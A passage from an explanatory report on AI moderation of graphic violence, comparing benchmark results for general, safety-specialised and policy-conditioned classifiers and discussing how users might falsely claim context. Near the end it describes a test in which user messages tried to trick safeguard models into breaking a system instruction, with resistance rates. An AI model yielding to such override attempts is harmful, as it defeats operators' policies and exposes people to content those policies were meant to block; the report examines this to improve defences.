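A single severity level doesn't show which of the seven dimensions produced it. A graphic but educational response and a bloodless but approving one could get the same level, though a novelist and a hate-speech moderator would want to treat them differently. The classifier also learned severity levels from only 2,600 training examples, whose labels came from whichever generator had written the response, so it may have learned to recognise the generators' styles as well as severity. The expert-labelled test is a limited check on this because its responses came from the same rewriting and selection process as the generators' training examples.

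### Written rules compared with past decisions

Another approach is to tell the model what the policy is. In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues published ModerationBench, a test of how well general-purpose models that read text and images can apply Bluesky's policy. It contains 4,000 posts in four equal groups:

- **Random posts.** The researchers judged 2.7 per cent of these unsafe.
- **Posts that Bluesky had labelled.** They judged 83.7 per cent unsafe.
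- **Unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones.** They judged 34.6 per cent unsafe.
- **Posts from verified organisations.** These included news media, universities, governments and charities, and the researchers judged none unsafe.

Two researchers judged every post, and a third settled most of their disagreements. "Unsafe" here means that one of Bluesky's labels applies, not necessarily that Bluesky should take the post down.

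Majumdar and colleagues gave the models different amounts of the policy. The shortest version had only each label's name and a one-sentence definition. Other versions added detailed rules about what each label covers, or Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the reasons for its rules, or both. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules that its human moderators use, so the researchers based many of the detailed rules on Hive's guide, with an AI model's help.

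With definitions alone, the models flagged far more random posts than the researchers did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. The guidelines helped too, but less consistently, and two models flagged no fewer posts after reading them. With the whole policy, the leading models scored as follows on random posts:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
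| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba, open-weight) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini's score is nearly three times Bluesky's. The models found much more of the unsafe material than Bluesky did, but everything Bluesky flagged was unsafe. Gemini's balance may be better for a warning label, but if a platform deleted everything Gemini flagged, almost half of the deletions would be mistakes.

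The size of Gemini's lead is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Majumdar and colleagues report that Bluesky had flagged 0.6 per cent of the random posts, or six of the 27 unsafe ones. That would give Bluesky a recall of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.36, and Gemini's score would be about 1.7 times as high. With only 27 unsafe posts, two or three decisions can change the scores noticeably.

#### Learning from precedents

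The researchers also tested the models with past decisions instead of detailed rules. They provided the label definitions, ten posts for each of Bluesky's labels, and ten safe posts. When the examples were typical of their labels, Gemini reached an F1 of 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy. A capable model can apparently infer much of a policy from well-chosen examples, even though each example records only the decision.

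When the models saw the past decisions that most resembled the post under review, instead of typical examples, the average false-positive rate across ten models rose from 13.6 to 28.7 per cent. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that several models were matching superficial words or visual features. That is the danger with one-bit labels, but the increase was concentrated in the label "rude", so it isn't direct evidence about gore.

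Running GPT-5.6 Terra on the whole benchmark also cost more with examples, at about $2,001 with typical examples compared with about $63 with the full written policy.

#### Models specialised in safety

Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to detect unsafe requests and answers under a fixed set of categories. Majumdar and colleagues ran it with those categories and again with Bluesky's policy. They also tested Shieldstral, a small model trained to follow whatever policy it is given.

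| Model | Policy | Posts from verified organisations flagged | F1 on random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 15.3% | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 4.5% | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 2.0% | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 7.3% | 0.13 |
| Mistral | Bluesky's | 1.6% | 0.35 |

Llama Guard flagged about 150 of 1,000 posts from organisations such as newspapers and universities when it applied its own categories, and about 45 when it applied Bluesky's policy. Although it responded to the change, it still did worse than Llama 4 Scout, the general model used for comparison. The researchers conclude that training on a fixed set of categories makes a model harder to steer.

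Shieldstral's result suggests that training on many policies is not enough to solve the problem. It flagged 34 per cent of random posts, and few of those flags were correct. Its size may partly explain this, since Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and the Mistral model in the comparison apparently has 24 billion.

#### The graphic-media label on its own

Majumdar and colleagues report only partial results for graphic media, with no separate precision, recall, F1 or flagging rate, even in the appendices. Llama Guard often missed graphic media even when Bluesky's policy defined it. In another comparison, Gemma's classification of 27 posts that Bluesky had labelled changed from safe with the written policy to unsafe with examples. Gemma classified five of these as graphic media, but the researchers' own judgements supported that for at most one.

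Singh and colleagues agreed that 80.2 per cent of 111 posts given the graphic-media label by Bluesky's deployed system were unsafe, compared with 100 per cent for pornography. The labelled images they considered harmless included film stills.

The improvement from detailed rules is also weak evidence that models learned to judge the context of violence. For graphic media, the rules mostly list visible things, such as gunshot wounds, severed fingers and bodies in a morgue. They contain no exception for news or medicine, so a model could follow them perfectly and still ignore why someone posted the picture.

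The annotators had little context either, because they judged each post without seeing the conversation around it, linked pages or information about the account. A model that looked up the account and found that it belonged to a war photographer might make a better decision than the annotators and be marked wrong for it.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A policy-conditioned classifier takes a written policy and a piece of content as separate inputs and decides whether the content breaks the policy. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard. They reason step by step before answering, and the developer can read the reasoning. The developer can change what counts as a violation by editing the policy, without changing the model.

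OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool to apply policies by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. In some areas, such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI now uses smaller, faster classifiers to pick out relevant content for the slower tool to assess. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power.

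The user guide recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short examples close to the boundary. A policy for the mocking post about the leg wound might read:

> Answer 1 if the author takes pleasure in a real person's injury or invites others to. Answer 0 for news, history, medicine and clearly fictional scenes without such remarks, however detailed the injury. If you cannot tell whether the person is real, send the post to a human reviewer.

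The amount of detail doesn't decide the answer here, and the model doesn't have to guess why earlier annotators objected to something. OpenAI suggests 400 to 600 tokens as the best length for a policy, though the models can handle about 10,000. Meta's 26,298 words of moderation policy would therefore need heavy editing, and a hurried editor might well cut the exceptions first. Adding more policies to the same prompt also slightly reduces accuracy.

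OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made policies that developers can use with gpt-oss-safeguard, including one on graphic violence and another on romantic or violent roleplay. A reading app could apply these to teenagers and a more permissive policy to adults without training a second classifier.

#### How accurate they are

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models had to apply several policies to a text and get every one right. The larger safeguard model did so for 46.3 per cent of the texts, compared with 32.5 per cent for the general model it was built from and 52.2 per cent for Safety Reasoner. On the test data from OpenAI's 2022 moderation paper, both safeguard models reached an F1 of 82.9 per cent. None of these figures covers graphic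 violence separately, and the models read only text, so they can't judge a photograph without a description.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, but doesn't say which classifiers or by how much. This is compatible with the information argument, because a classifier can learn a lot from labels that depend on the right things. If a company's annotators have carefully applied one stable policy to 50,000 posts, training on those posts may well be the best option. But if they labelled only the amount of gore, more examples will only make the classifier better at detecting gore.

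Other researchers have tested how classifiers perform when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) used 2,000 test cases and 28 versions of image policies, and found existing classifiers brittle to such changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains an image classifier under one policy and tests it under others that define harm differently.

The supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* contains five test policies that an AI model wrote. One bans gratuitous gore but exempts news, education, medicine, art and recognisable fiction. It also bans pictures of mutilation with a humorous caption. Another policy permits horror art outright. A classifier that has learned only "gore is unsafe" can't satisfy both. A classifier that reads the policies might, but it also needs the context they refer to. For example, it can't apply the ban on humorous captions if it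 receives a photograph without the caption.

#### Policies for the assistant itself

Jingyu Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar idea for assistants in 2024, called controllable safety alignment (CoSA). The operator who deploys the assistant describes in plain language what it may and may not produce. This description goes into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user types anything. Training teaches the model to follow many such descriptions, so the operator can change the limits without retraining it.

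A game studio could permit dismemberment in battle scenes but forbid violence against real people. A history site could permit accurate accounts of atrocities but forbid jokes about the victims.

CoSA's scoring rewards a helpful answer if the deployment permits it and penalises it if the deployment forbids it. A refusal scores roughly zero. A model that refused every violent request would therefore gain nothing from the game studio's requests.

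### False claims of context

The obvious objection is that people lie. A gore collector can type "for news purposes" under a video, and someone who wants to humiliate a neighbour can tell an assistant that the neighbour is a character in a novel. If a classifier accepts such claims, people have an incentive to make false ones.

Suppose a platform blocks each of the same 1,000 graphic passages unless its poster states a legitimate purpose. Of the 950 legitimate posters, 760 state one, and so do 25 of the 50 others. The platform blocks 215 passages, 190 of them wrongly. That is far better than the 950 wrongful blocks that would come from blocking every passage, but the platform now misses half of the gratuitous ones. If the 25 gratuitous posters it blocked then learn to state a legitimate purpose, the platform catches no gratuitous passages and still blocks 190 legitimate posters who didn't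 know they had to give a reason.

Platforms and developers can answer part of the objection by supplying context that the user can't forge. A hospital can check that the person who pasted in a trauma note is logged in as a surgeon. A social network can check whether a verified newspaper posted a video and whether the same footage circulated last year with a different story. YouTube may consider official industry ratings, which uploaders can't assign themselves, when deciding whether to keep graphic educational or artistic material.

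The model also has to give this information priority over what the user writes. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. In the user guide's setup, the policy goes in the system message and the content to be judged goes in the user message. A developer could put verified facts about the account in the system message with the policy, where the poster can't edit them.

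Putting an instruction out of the user's reach doesn't guarantee that the model will obey it. In one test, OpenAI used a system message to tell its safeguard models never to produce a certain phrase, then tried to trick them into producing it with user messages. The larger model resisted 81 per cent of the time and the smaller one 64 per cent. When the instruction came from the developer, the smaller model resisted only 44 per cent of the time. These tests treated the models as chatbots, which OpenAI doesn't recommend, so they don't show how often a post could get a classifier to label it journalism.

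Verified context can also mislead. An operator may correctly tell an assistant that the app's users write horror, but one of those users may be writing about his former wife. The operator's statement describes users in general and doesn't show that a particular request is harmless. A verified newspaper can likewise publish a cruel caption, so the classifier still has to check the caption.

The people least able to prove the context of their footage are often witnesses. If a platform accepted only context it could verify, it would keep broadcasters' posts and delete the witness footage that broadcasters rely on. A platform might reasonably accept a witness's unverified explanation, put the video behind a warning screen and have a person check it later.

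The amount of proof required should depend on what a user could get by lying. If a user falsely claims to be a novelist and gets a bloody paragraph about an invented soldier, the lie does little harm. If the user tells the same lie to get a paragraph about a real neighbour, they could post it under her photograph, so an operator has good reason to be stricter in that case.
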